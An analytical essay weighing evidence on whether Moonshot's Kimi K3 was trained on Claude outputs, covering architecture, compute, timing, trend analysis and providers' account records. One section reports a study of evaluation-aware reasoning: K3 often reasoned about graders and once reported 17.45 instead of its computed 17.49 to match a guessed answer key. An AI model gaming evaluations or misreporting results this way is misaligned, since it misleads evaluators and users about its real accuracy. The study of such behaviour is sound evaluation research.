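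The best-documented part of the improvement is a change to attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens when it processes the current one. In ordinary attention, the model stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key k and a value v. For each new token it computes a query q, compares q with every stored key, and averages the values according to how well their keys match. The store keeps growing, and by the millionth token each step requires a million comparisons. Moonshot's replacement, Kimi Delta Attention, belongs to a family of methods that use the raw match between query and key as the weight. This allows a rearrangement, as the newsletter codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*:

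Σᵢ (qₜ · kᵢ) vᵢ = qₜᵀ S, where S = Σᵢ kᵢ vᵢᵀ

S is a table of 128 by 128 numbers however long the text becomes, so old entries blend together in it. Kimi Delta Attention reduces this problem by letting each of the 128 rows fade at its own rate, and by removing what a key used to retrieve before writing the new value. A table of fixed size still can't return an exact word from far back, so K3 keeps a compressed form of ordinary attention in 24 of its 93 layers. Only those layers need more memory as the text gets longer, which cuts the growth by a factor of 93/24, or about 3.9.

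The saving matters most for long tasks, such as repairing a large program over several hours, because it lets a developer have the model practise them more often. Moonshot's post-training relied heavily on this kind of practice. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, reports that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes for training and evaluation. A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer in which the model can run programs and see the results. Moonshot could save a sandbox's state in 133 milliseconds and restore it in 49. The number of sandboxes is in the same range as the tens of millions of attempts that Lambert described for a large reinforcement-learning run, though it includes evaluation and one attempt may use several sandboxes.

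Moonshot next trained nine specialists, covering three domains (general, agentic and coding) at three levels of reasoning effort. genaiassembling writes that Moonshot built all nine in-house. To merge them, Moonshot had a single student model write its own attempts, which the relevant specialist scored. This supports the innocent reading of "multi-teacher distillation" in the report, that the teachers were Moonshot's own models.

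The sandboxes show how much practice the model had, but not who wrote the tasks. Moonshot already had experience making its own. In July 2025, *Kimi K2* described a large pipeline for synthesising tool-use training data, and reinforcement learning in both real and synthetic environments. Moonshot could have scaled up that pipeline for K3 or had Claude write some of the new tasks, and the number of sandboxes would be the same either way.

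Much of the rest came from published research, a good part of it by DeepSeek. The compressed attention in the 24 layers comes from DeepSeek-V2, and the division between experts that every token uses and experts that the router selects comes from DeepSeekMoE. Moonshot also improved on DeepSeek's method for spreading tokens evenly across experts. With 16 of 896 experts in use, each should receive about 1.8% of tokens, but routers tend to favour a few, which then learn more and attract still more tokens. DeepSeek-V3 corrects this by lowering an overused expert's score by a fixed amount after each step, regardless of the size of the imbalance. Moonshot calculates the correction from the actual distribution of scores in the batch, so a large imbalance immediately gets a large correction.

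Ideas like these are available to every competent developer, so gains based on them should appear at several companies within a few months of each other. Zvi also thinks Moonshot studies what American models produce and copies the techniques behind it. This practice is hard to classify. It isn't distillation, because the outputs never enter the training data, but they do guide Moonshot's engineers.

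K3 may even have contributed to its own development. Moonshot says an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation in the late stages, which means rewriting the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. In one published case, K3 cut such a program's running time from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds. Savings like this let a company do more training on the same chips.

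### Computing power and the chips in Thailand

K3 takes about three times as much computation per token to train, and how long that takes depends on the chips. At 30% of an Nvidia H100's peak speed, 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations take about 9 million chip-hours, so ten thousand H100s would need about 38 days. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules for China, has roughly a seventh of the H100's speed for this arithmetic, so ten thousand of them would need about eight months. Moonshot has access to some H20s, because it mentions running benchmarks on them in the notes to its launch post. Nobody outside the company knows which chips it used for K3 or how many.

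If true, Kratsios's allegation about the GB300 servers and the chips in Thailand would help explain how Moonshot could train a model of this size, but for now it is an assertion by an official whose government was considering sanctions. K3 itself provides only weak evidence for it. From fine-tuning onwards, Moonshot trained the model to work with weights stored in a four-bit format that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, handle directly. But Nvidia lists Blackwell as supported hardware for running K3, and a company that wanted foreign cloud firms to host its model would have chosen a format that suits their chips even if it owned none. Moonshot also had to pause new subscriptions within days of the launch because it couldn't meet demand, which suggests it was short of chips, at least for serving customers.

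The allegation about chips weakens the case that distillation produced the gain, because the more computing power Moonshot had, the less of K3's improvement has to be attributed to Fable's outputs. People who cite the two allegations together as proof that K3 is a copy overlook this, though both could be true and a government might reasonably object to both.

### What an original architecture is evidence of

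Outsiders can check K3's architecture more easily than any other part of Moonshot's account. The code is public, and the configuration file that comes with the weights lists by number the 24 layers that use ordinary attention. Moonshot first released Kimi Delta Attention in October 2025, eight months before Fable came out, in a 48-billion-parameter test model called Kimi Linear. Moonshot also could not have extracted the design from Claude, because a model's answers don't reveal how its layers work. These facts are good evidence that Moonshot does serious research on pre-training.

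It is much weaker evidence of what Moonshot used in post-training. Suppose the company had fine-tuned K3 twice from the same starting point, once on examples from its own models and once on examples from Claude. Both versions would have 93 layers, 896 experts and the same attention code. Only their parameter values would differ, so an outsider couldn't use the architecture to tell which version was which.

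An original architecture is also not much more likely at a company that doesn't extract than at one that does. A company with talented researchers and too few chips can invent an efficient architecture, but the shortage also gives it a motive to save compute by training on a rival model's outputs. The likelihood ratio is therefore probably close to 1. Zvi assumes that Moonshot would distill even if it helped only a little.

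Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated from K3's performance without step-by-step reasoning that its pre-training was about halfway in quality between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, or about eight months behind the frontier. Zvi Mowshowitz judged that K3's post-training was closer to the frontier than that, and attributed this at least partly to distillation. A company that was better at reinforcement learning than at pre-training would show the same pattern, so it isn't strong evidence of distillation, but it does indicate that post-training is the place to look. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. His view deserves some extra weight because his employer would gain more from the opposite conclusion.

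### Gains that appear mainly on benchmarks

Part of a sudden improvement may exist only in the test scores. Developers know which tests the press will quote, and they can choose training tasks that resemble those tests without training on the questions themselves. They can also choose settings that raise the scores. Moonshot ran K3 at maximum reasoning effort throughout and used its own Kimi Code software to operate the model on several coding tests. It did acknowledge that K3 had a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

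The most detailed evidence comes from LatchBio, a company that makes software and benchmarks for biology. On most of its tests, K3 performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, well below what the company had expected from K3's coding scores. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* examines 2,544 records of K3 working through these problems. In about 61% of them, K3's reasoning mentioned a grader, a reference answer, or how the test was probably built. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, between 10% and 14% for the GPT-5.6 models, and zero for Grok 4.5.

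LatchBio tested whether its own instructions were causing K3 to mention being evaluated. One version of a task told the model to save its answer in a file whose name identified the task as an evaluation. Another version removed every reference to evaluation and grading. K3 mentioned the evaluation in 26% of runs on the first version and 29% on the second, so the tendency evidently came from the model itself. In one genetics problem, K3 calculated 17.49 but favored reporting 17.45, because that figure was part of the answer it inferred the test's designer had intended.

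The comparison between models is less reliable than the finding about K3. LatchBio searched the reasoning for key phrases and treats its rates as a lower bound, since a model can reason about a grader without using any of them. But the search also counted phrases such as "required fields" and "synthetic data", which often appear in ordinary work. K3's reasoning is also readable, unlike that of most closed models, so Claude and GPT may reason about graders more than outsiders can see. LatchBio suspects that other models are aware of evaluations but less explicit about it.

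On LatchBio's tests, the K3 runs that mentioned the evaluation tended to score lower than those that didn't, and they used about four times as many tokens. These results don't show that K3's attention to graders inflated its scores. LatchBio takes them as a sign that its benchmarks are robust to this behaviour, but it wrote the benchmarks and so has an interest in that conclusion. Hard problems may instead lead to longer reasoning, more mentions of graders and more wrong answers. Attention to graders could still raise scores on tests whose expected answers are easier to guess, and LatchBio did not run any of the coding benchmarks that made K3 famous.

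The study also gives slight evidence about where K3's habits came from. Training on millions of scored attempts is an obvious way for a model to learn to think about scoring, and Moonshot says it gave K3 a great many. If K3 had picked up the habit by imitating Claude, one might expect it to look like Claude's. But Sonnet 5's matches came almost entirely from the tasks that did not mention evaluation, where it tended to make up plausible data, while K3's appeared whether or not the instructions mentioned a test. This favours Moonshot's own reinforcement learning as the source of this one habit, though it isn't evidence about where K3 learned to program.

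### Whether there was time to use Fable

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew it, and brought it back on 1 July, fifteen days before K3's release. Hancock and Lambert both doubted that this left enough time for Fable to account for K3.

They have a good case, and Moonshot's launch post strengthens it. A company has to stop training a model and test it before announcing it. Moonshot averaged several of its benchmarks over three runs, gave models up to 24 hours on a set of programming tasks, and had K3 spend 48 hours designing a chip. The final version of K3 must therefore have existed some days before 16 July. That leaves perhaps ten of the fifteen days after Fable's return for training. K3's knowledge also reportedly stops in early 2026, so Moonshot had probably collected most of its pre-training data months before Fable existed.

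K3 therefore could not have been pre-trained on Fable's outputs. But the period to count is the 37 days from 9 June, when Fable became available, to K3's launch on 16 July, rather than the fifteen days Randy Xian joked about. The government forced Fable's withdrawal about a month before the launch, in mid-June, so customers could use it for a week, give or take a few days. Anyone who collected its outputs in that time had until 16 July to use them.

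A week is long enough to collect a useful amount of text. Suppose that a thousand accounts each sent 100 requests a day for seven days (the numbers are invented). That makes 700,000 exchanges. At 5,000 tokens each, they would contain 3.5 billion tokens, about a third of the open reasoning dataset OpenThoughts3, and would cost $175,000 at Fable's output price. Training on them would also be quick. By the same rule of thumb as before, one pass takes

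6 × 104.2 billion × 3.5 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10²¹ operations

At 30% of peak speed, a thousand H100s would finish the fine-tuning in about two hours but would need more than a year for K3's pre-training. Hancock's argument applies to training a model from scratch, but not to fine-tuning one that is nearly finished.

The order of the work is a harder problem, because a teacher's worked examples help most before reinforcement learning begins. If Fable's outputs arrived in mid-June, Moonshot would have had to repeat most of K3's post-training in under a month, or add the new examples near the end and risk damaging skills the model already had. Adding them late is quite feasible, and could have improved, for instance, how K3 lays out a web page or organises a long programming session. It is much less plausible that a late addition produced most of the gain over K2.

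Moonshot had access to Fable before the launch. In the notes to its benchmark table, it describes running Fable on SWE-Marathon and PostTrainBench. A third party ran Fable for at least one other comparison. Labs normally test rivals' models before a launch, and this testing leaves them with the rival's complete attempts at hard programming tasks, which a distiller would also want. So Moonshot or its contractors would have sent some traffic to Fable even if none of Fable's output went into training.

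The timing is a serious problem for Kratsios's specific claim about Fable, because K3 would have had to learn from Fable in the last five weeks of its development. But K3 could still have learned from older Claude models, because Moonshot could have used the 3.4 million exchanges Anthropic counted in February at any stage of K3's post-training.

### Measuring a leap

Whether K3 improved by more than one should have expected depends on the expectation. The size of a leap can be written as a residual, the difference between a model's score and the score that earlier releases predict:

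z = (observed score − predicted score) / usual error

The usual error is the typical distance between earlier models and their own predictions. Suppose that a developer's five previous models improved by 1 point a month on some index and usually landed within about 2 points of the line. The last one scored 50. Six months later the prediction is 56, and the new model scores 61:

z = (61 − 56) / 2 = 2.5

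If the errors follow a bell curve, a result this far above the line turns up by chance about once in 23 releases, after the usual correction for having only five earlier models from which to estimate the curve's width. If the width were known exactly, the figure would be about once in 160. Such a result is surprising, but companies release enough models that a few will score this far above the line by luck.

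The comparison should also account for what outsiders know about the new model. If 2 of its 61 points come from training aimed at the benchmarks, the adjusted score is 59 and z falls to 1.5. If the model is also much larger than the earlier ones, and its size alone should add 2 points, the prediction rises to 58 and z falls to 0.5. Extraction or an unpublished research result could explain some of the remaining gap.

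The most useful figure for K3 is its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one scale. Zvi reported shortly after the launch that K3's preliminary, unofficial score lay exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, between the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. That makes z about zero. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, wrote after using K3 that it was roughly where he would have expected on the curve.

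This fits badly with the surprise that greeted K3 in July. Part of the explanation is that people were reacting to K3's best results, such as first place in front-end coding, while the index also averages in its weaker ones. In addition, the Chinese trend line follows the country's best models, whichever company made them, whereas a capability leap is a gain beyond the developer's own earlier progress. K3 could therefore follow the Chinese trend and still be a leap for Moonshot. On Artificial Analysis's index, it scored six points above the next open model, GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company. Calculating Moonshot's own residual would require starting from K2.6, the last of several models it released between K2 and K3, because comparing K3 with K2 treats a year of progress as a single step.

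### The gap between Chinese and American models

We can also express the trend as the number of months earlier that an American company had an equally good model. The estimates below all come from Zvi's account of K3.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, before K3 | Open and closed models on narrow cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| The same institute, a year earlier | The same | 6 to 10 months |
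| Unofficial Epoch index result | K3 with OpenAI and Anthropic, over many benchmarks | 6 months |
| Greenblatt | Quality of K3's pre-training | About 8 months |
| Zvi | K3 overall | At least 4, most likely 6 |

The British institute's figure of 4 to 7 months does not directly apply to K3, which the institute had not yet tested. The figure also measures something that open models are relatively good at. On longer exercises, in which a model must work through a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

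Chinese companies can be fewer months behind American ones without having caught up in ability. The middle of the institute's range fell from 8 months to 5.5. If American models were improving about 45% faster than a year earlier, they made as much progress in 5.5 months as they previously had in 8, so the gap in ability stayed the same. Zvi says roughly this when he writes that the gap is fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

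The length of the lag can't show whether Chinese companies depend on extraction. One would expect a steady lag of about half a year if they did, because they couldn't train on an American model's outputs until they had access to the model. One would also expect that lag if they read American companies' papers, copied their products and had fewer chips.

### When the trend already includes extraction

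A residual measures a model against its predecessors, which is a serious problem if the predecessors used extraction too. Suppose extracted outputs add 4 points to every model a company releases. The trend line is then 4 points higher than the company could have managed alone, and each new model falls on that line, so every z is close to zero. The residual therefore reveals extraction only when the size of its contribution changes.

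If Anthropic and the American agencies are right, the Chinese trend line has included gains from extraction since late 2024, so K3's position on the line doesn't rule out that Moonshot used Claude. It is better evidence that Fable's outputs didn't give K3 a large boost beyond what Moonshot had been getting from older models. Because Fable was new, such a boost should have put K3 above the line, unless something else offset it.

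The same reasoning suggests a test for future releases. If Anthropic and OpenAI cut off a company that had depended on their outputs, its next models should fall below its old trend, while those of independent developers should not. If the usual error is 2 points, a model that fell 4 points below trend would have a z of −2, which is just about detectable in a single release. A 1-point shortfall would give a z of −0.5, and it would take many releases to distinguish that from chance.

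## Evidence in the account records of the company that was queried

Every request to Claude or GPT passes through an account, and the company that runs the model can record the request and the answer, the time, the payment details, the network address, and technical information about the software that sent the request. These records often show who queried whom, which a performance trend can't. They are private, so outsiders depend on what Anthropic and OpenAI choose to publish.

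### From unusual traffic to a named company

A single request rarely looks suspicious. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning, which any business might send. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

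The American agencies' September advisory lists other signs, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Accounts may run continuously, new subscriptions may reach their usage limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts may act in sync.

Each of these signs also has innocent causes, and because extraction is rare, most of the accounts that show one sign will be innocent. Suppose that a provider has 10 million accounts and that 24,000 of them belong to extraction campaigns. A detector for repetitive prompts catches 90% of the 24,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (The 24,000 is Anthropic's count from February, and the other numbers are invented.) The share of flagged accounts that are really extracting is

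21,600 / (21,600 + 99,760) ≈ 18%

Now suppose that 80% of the flagged extraction accounts share a payment card or network address with other flagged accounts, but only 1% of the flagged innocent ones do. If the provider keeps only the accounts with such a link, the share rises to

17,280 / (17,280 + 998) ≈ 95%

Accounts that share payment cards or addresses are much better evidence of systematic extraction than accounts with heavy use, provided that innocent customers seldom share these details. But customers who buy through the same reseller often share them.

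The provider still has to work out who controls the accounts. Anthropic said in February that it had relied on network addresses, request metadata (the technical information that accompanies a request) and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. DeepSeek's accounts had synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. The metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

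A match to named staff is strong evidence of who used the matched accounts, but Anthropic did not say how many accounts matched. If it could connect staff to only 20 of several hundred accounts, for example, its attribution of the others would depend on their links to those 20.

### The disclosures of 2026

OpenAI made the first of the year's accusations on 12 February in a memo to the House Select Committee on China, which it released publicly, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). OpenAI wrote that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. The passages quoted by The News describe how DeepSeek's employees got access but don't include how much output they collected. DeepSeek and its parent company,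 High-Flyer, did not immediately respond.

Anthropic published its first figures on 23 February. It attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax over 16 million exchanges made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's share of the exchanges was under 1%. Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models the same month, according to Just Security.

In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic told the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges. Euronext reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The press learned of the letter from a copy that Bloomberg had seen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

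Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger figures and accuses more companies, including Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts in July to make the company's models reveal their hidden reasoning. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the operators were a single actor.

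| Disclosure | Accused company | Exchanges or requests | Accounts or users | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given | not given |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | hundreds | not given |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | not given |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June |
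| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak | May to July |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | May to July |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | not given | 14 days in July |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign | 17 days in June and July |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days in March and April |
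| OpenAI, September | Moonshot, for the core cluster | 16,000 on 24 and 25 July | over 4,000 on those days, over 15,000 in all | 1 to 28 July |

The individual accounts often sent few requests. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges, over almost 25,000 accounts and 45 days, average about 26 per account per day, which a programmer using Claude through coding software could easily send in a morning. The 16,000 requests that OpenAI found came from 4,000 users, an average of four each over two days. No limit on individual use would have caught these users. OpenAI found them because their requests followed the same pattern.

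The two counts for Alibaba overlap in May and early June, so they can't be added together. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place between 6 June and 31 July. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period that the letter covered. Anthropic has not explained the difference. Alibaba may have sped up after Anthropic complained, or Anthropic may have later attributed traffic to Alibaba that it had not counted in June. In the second case, the totals would depend heavily on how Anthropic attributes accounts.

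Anthropic published totals, descriptions of methods and a few approximate prompts, but no logs. In the same September report, it listed the web domains and a network address of a fraudulent dating-app business so that other companies could look for them in their own records. It listed none for the distillation campaigns, so other companies can't check the case against Moonshot in the same way. Anthropic may have good reasons for leaving them out, since many of the accounts used stolen credentials and the details could help the operators avoid detection.

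OpenAI published even less. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company cited no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* pointed out that OpenAI also did not say how often the attempts succeeded, which models they targeted, or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

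### MiniMax

MiniMax is the strongest case of extraction for training because Anthropic says it detected the traffic before MiniMax released the model it was training, so the launch can't have prompted the search. Kratsios accused Moonshot only after K3's surprising launch. A provider that searches its records after such a launch will find many odd-looking accounts, and some may seem to fit by chance. MiniMax also had Claude's answers while it could still train on them.

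When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is weaker evidence of distillation than it first appears. A company collecting training data would want outputs from the best available model, but a company that used Claude in a coding product, or a reseller whose customers wanted the newest model, would also be expected to switch.

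Anthropic later reported that MiniMax ran a reseller through a shell company that concealed the connection. If some of the 13 million exchanges came from the reseller's customers, those customers would have asked for plenty of programming help and tried the new model promptly. Anthropic said in February that the prompts differed from normal use in their volume, structure and focus, which would be evidence against this explanation, but it did not publish a sample of MiniMax's prompts.

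Anthropic thinks MiniMax set up the reseller to harvest exchanges for training, because it offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and not MiniMax's own. That selection is weak evidence, because customers in China can buy Chinese models directly but not Claude, so a reseller with no interest in training data might offer the same models. The hidden ownership is more suspicious, although MiniMax would also have had reason to hide an ordinary resale business that broke Anthropic's rules.

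Anthropic knew which skills the prompts targeted, so it could have made the case much stronger by recording a prediction, before the launch, that MiniMax's new model would improve most in those skills, and then comparing the prediction with the model's scores. It published no such comparison. It also did not name MiniMax's model or the new Claude model, which makes it hard for outsiders to check even the order of events.

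### Benchmarking, product work and resellers

AI companies have ordinary reasons to send a rival's model a large number of requests. A company that tests Claude on 500 programming tasks, running each task three times with 50 requests per run, would send 75,000 requests. If Anthropic counts each request as an exchange, two such tests would match the number it attributed to DeepSeek in February. Matching Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would take more than 300 tests.

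Benchmarking could therefore plausibly explain a small number of requests, but not the large numbers. Even DeepSeek's requests don't fit benchmarking well, because asking Claude to grade answers or reconstruct reasoning is not a normal way to measure how good Claude is.

Product work can produce much larger numbers. Anthropic said in September that Moonshot had forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and shown customers the replies as if they came from Kimi. It counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period. At the same rate, the total from May to July would be about 2.8 million, or 12% of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges. Anthropic said Moonshot saved at least some of the forwarded exchanges for training. Any answers it did not save would have contributed nothing to Kimi's training.

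If Anthropic is right about the forwarding, tests of Kimi that people ran through Moonshot's own service are also in doubt, because Claude may have written some of the answers. Tests on the published weights don't have this problem.

According to Anthropic, Alibaba's engineers also used Claude to help with their internal software, their reinforcement-learning environments and research on model architecture. This breaks Anthropic's access rules and may well have helped Alibaba, but the engineers could do all of it without training a model on Claude's text. Anthropic did not say how many of the 151 million exchanges involved this work.

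Resellers make it harder to tell which company sent a request. In February, Anthropic described a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. In September, it reported that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore has to attribute individual requests or groups of requests to a company, rather than whole accounts, and it has not published an error rate for this.

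Resellers can also hide extraction completely. According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained on conversations with Claude that it bought from data vendors, who had collected them from users of other companies' applications. A company can train on Claude's outputs in this way without sending Claude any requests, and the conversations would look like ordinary use in Anthropic's records. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that American AI companies detect and prevent misuse of their models "with mixed success". The published counts may therefore be too high because they include other kinds of use, or too low because some extraction went undetected.

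### What the records reveal about training

An account record can establish which account asked for what, and when, but it usually ends when the provider delivers the answer.

The exception is a company that uses Claude to build its training system. Anthropic said SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor training runs, while Zhipu had it clean up reasoning traces for training its GLM models. If an engineer asks Claude to repair the program that feeds Claude's answers into a new model, Anthropic's record will contain the program, which is far better evidence of training than the number of requests.

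Anthropic may have similar evidence about other companies. It stated as fact that Alibaba had used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and that Moonshot had built software to extract Claude's reasoning for training. OpenAI was equally definite in February about the purpose of DeepSeek's code. But neither company explained how it knew what the answers were for, so outsiders can't tell whether either one had seen the training code or inferred the purpose from the requests.

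Even the training code would not show how much the outputs helped. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, says a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and how much computing power it has for training. The same number of exchanges could therefore produce quite different gains at Alibaba and at Moonshot.

Anthropic has tried to fill this gap with its own research, and said in September that distillation can bring a "significant uplift" in programming, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. Anthropic is well placed to run such an experiment because it can train a student on as much of Claude's output as it likes. But the September report has no scores, and it does not describe the student or compare Claude with an openly available teacher.

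### Moonshot's traffic and Kimi K3

Anthropic's September figures strengthen the case that Moonshot had plenty of Claude's outputs when it finished K3. The 23 million exchanges are almost seven times the February count. At the 5,000 tokens per exchange assumed earlier, they would contain 115 billion tokens. Some came too late to be used for K3, since the count includes the two weeks after its release. If Moonshot sent requests at a steady rate, it would have had about 15 million of the exchanges by the end of June.

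The figures support the claim that Moonshot distilled Fable much less strongly. Anthropic said that the campaigns it had found since February targeted its Opus-class models, and that only one distillation case in the September report involved Fable or its Mythos-class models. That case appears to be Zhipu's. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Most of the customer requests that Moonshot forwarded also went to Opus.

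Yet the NSA, CISA and FBI endorsed the Fable claim in the same month. They may have had information from intelligence sources or cloud companies that Anthropic lacked, or Anthropic may have left the episode out, since it presented its cases only as notable examples. But Anthropic had strong reason to include a campaign against its best public model by the company at the centre of the dispute. Its silence makes the specific claim about Fable somewhat less likely, though its figures make it more likely that K3 learned from older Claude models.

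OpenAI's report provides very little evidence about K3. The surge of requests on 24 and 25 July came more than a week after Moonshot had released the model. The earlier activity, from 1 July, was low in volume, and some of it may not have come from a competitor. According to Tom's Hardware, independent researchers were testing ways to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models in early July, and later reported the flaws to the companies. Their tests can't account for the thousands of users three weeks later, but they show that a method of extraction doesn't identify who is using it.

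The July requests could matter more for Moonshot's later models. In October, The Information reported that Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that DeepSeek had done the same for an updated V4.1-Flash. It cited unnamed people with direct knowledge. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* noted that nobody had independently published server logs, account records or training data to support the claim.

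Moonshot denied in July that it had created K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. The denial predates the September figures, and it could be true even if Moonshot's staff had collected millions of Claude's answers, because "created by distillation" suggests that another model's outputs were the main source of K3's abilities. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, although a firmer answer would have benefited his company.

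### Interests and access to the logs

Anthropic and OpenAI both want something from the governments they are informing. OpenAI sent its February memo to a committee on competition with China, and Anthropic wrote to the Senate Banking Committee ahead of a hearing on AI. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic also asked the government for help against Alibaba and other Chinese companies. High counts make that request more persuasive, so Anthropic has a reason to include doubtful traffic.

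Anthropic also has reasons not to exaggerate. Osmonbekov linked the Alibaba dispute to whether a company like Anthropic can defend its lead, which matters to anyone thinking of buying its shares. Announcing that a rival has taken 151 million exchanges is unlikely to reassure those investors. A false accusation against a large listed company such as Alibaba could also lead to a lawsuit. These reasons make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the campaigns. They are much weaker evidence that its totals are accurate, because most of the judgement calls are in the attribution and nobody outside the company can check them.

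Other critics object that Anthropic has no right to complain. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's February accusation with its agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The comparison is relevant to whether Anthropic deserves sympathy but doesn't affect whether its records are accurate.

Agreement between the accusers would be stronger evidence if they had worked independently. Anthropic and OpenAI hold separate records, and both named Moonshot. But Anthropic published its accusations first, and the companies exchange information about suspected distillers, so OpenAI's investigators may have already suspected Moonshot when they started. The American agencies may also have used the companies' information. An outside auditor could compare the raw records and determine how well each attribution is supported without the others, but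 none has published a review.

A court can obtain evidence that the parties would not volunteer. Engadget reported that Elon Musk, under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI, admitted that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. His admission established that a competitor had trained on the outputs it obtained, which account records usually can't show.

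## Evidence in what the new model says and how it writes

Few people can inspect Anthropic's account records, but anyone can question K3. If Moonshot trained it on Claude's text, K3 might call itself Claude or write like Claude. But a model can do either even if its developer extracted nothing.

### Why a model gives another model's name

A language model has no record of who built it. When a user asks for its name, it gives the answer its training makes most likely. Developers therefore teach a model its name during post-training, with examples of the right answer. If this teaching is weak, the model's answer reflects other text it has learned from. A reader of *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, a survey from March 2026, pointed out that some models trained on text from before 2022 claim to be Siri or Alexa, the assistants people were writing about then.

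Three explanations could account for K3 calling itself Claude. Moonshot may have extracted Claude's answers and trained K3 on them. Claude's answers may have contaminated K3's training data through web pages and shared datasets. Or K3 may have learned from an open model that had itself learned from Claude.

The open model could even be one of Moonshot's own. Users noticed Kimi K2.5 calling itself Claude when it came out in January, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. If K2.5 wrote some of the worked examples for K3's post-training, K3 could have learned to do the same without any new text from Claude. K2.5 also came out more than four months before Fable, so a Kimi model calling itself Claude is not evidence that Moonshot distilled Fable in particular.

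A model can learn to call itself by another model's name even if that name doesn't appear in the training text. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment from July that collected several teacher models' answers to 1,000 everyday questions, removed every answer that mentioned a model or an AI company, and fine-tuned open models on the rest. One of these was the base version of OLMo-3-32B, which had received no post-training. It called itself Claude 2.8% of the time after fine-tuning on answers written by people, and 52.8% of the time after fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4's answers.

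This probably happens because the web now contains a lot of text in Claude's style in which the speaker says it is Claude. A model that has learned this association and then learns to write in that style will also call itself Claude. To check, the experimenters had another model rewrite Sonnet's answers in broken "caveman" English. This removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three models they tried. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the increase in claims to be Claude shrank from 66 percentage points to 28, so something in the content of the answers must also have contributed.

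Moonshot could therefore have replaced "Claude" with "Kimi" throughout its data and still ended up with a model that called itself Claude. This refutes a popular argument in Moonshot's defence, that a company distilling Claude would have made that replacement. But the experiment also weakens the case for treating the name as a sign of large-scale copying, because a thousand answers were enough to produce it. That is about 0.03% of the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February.

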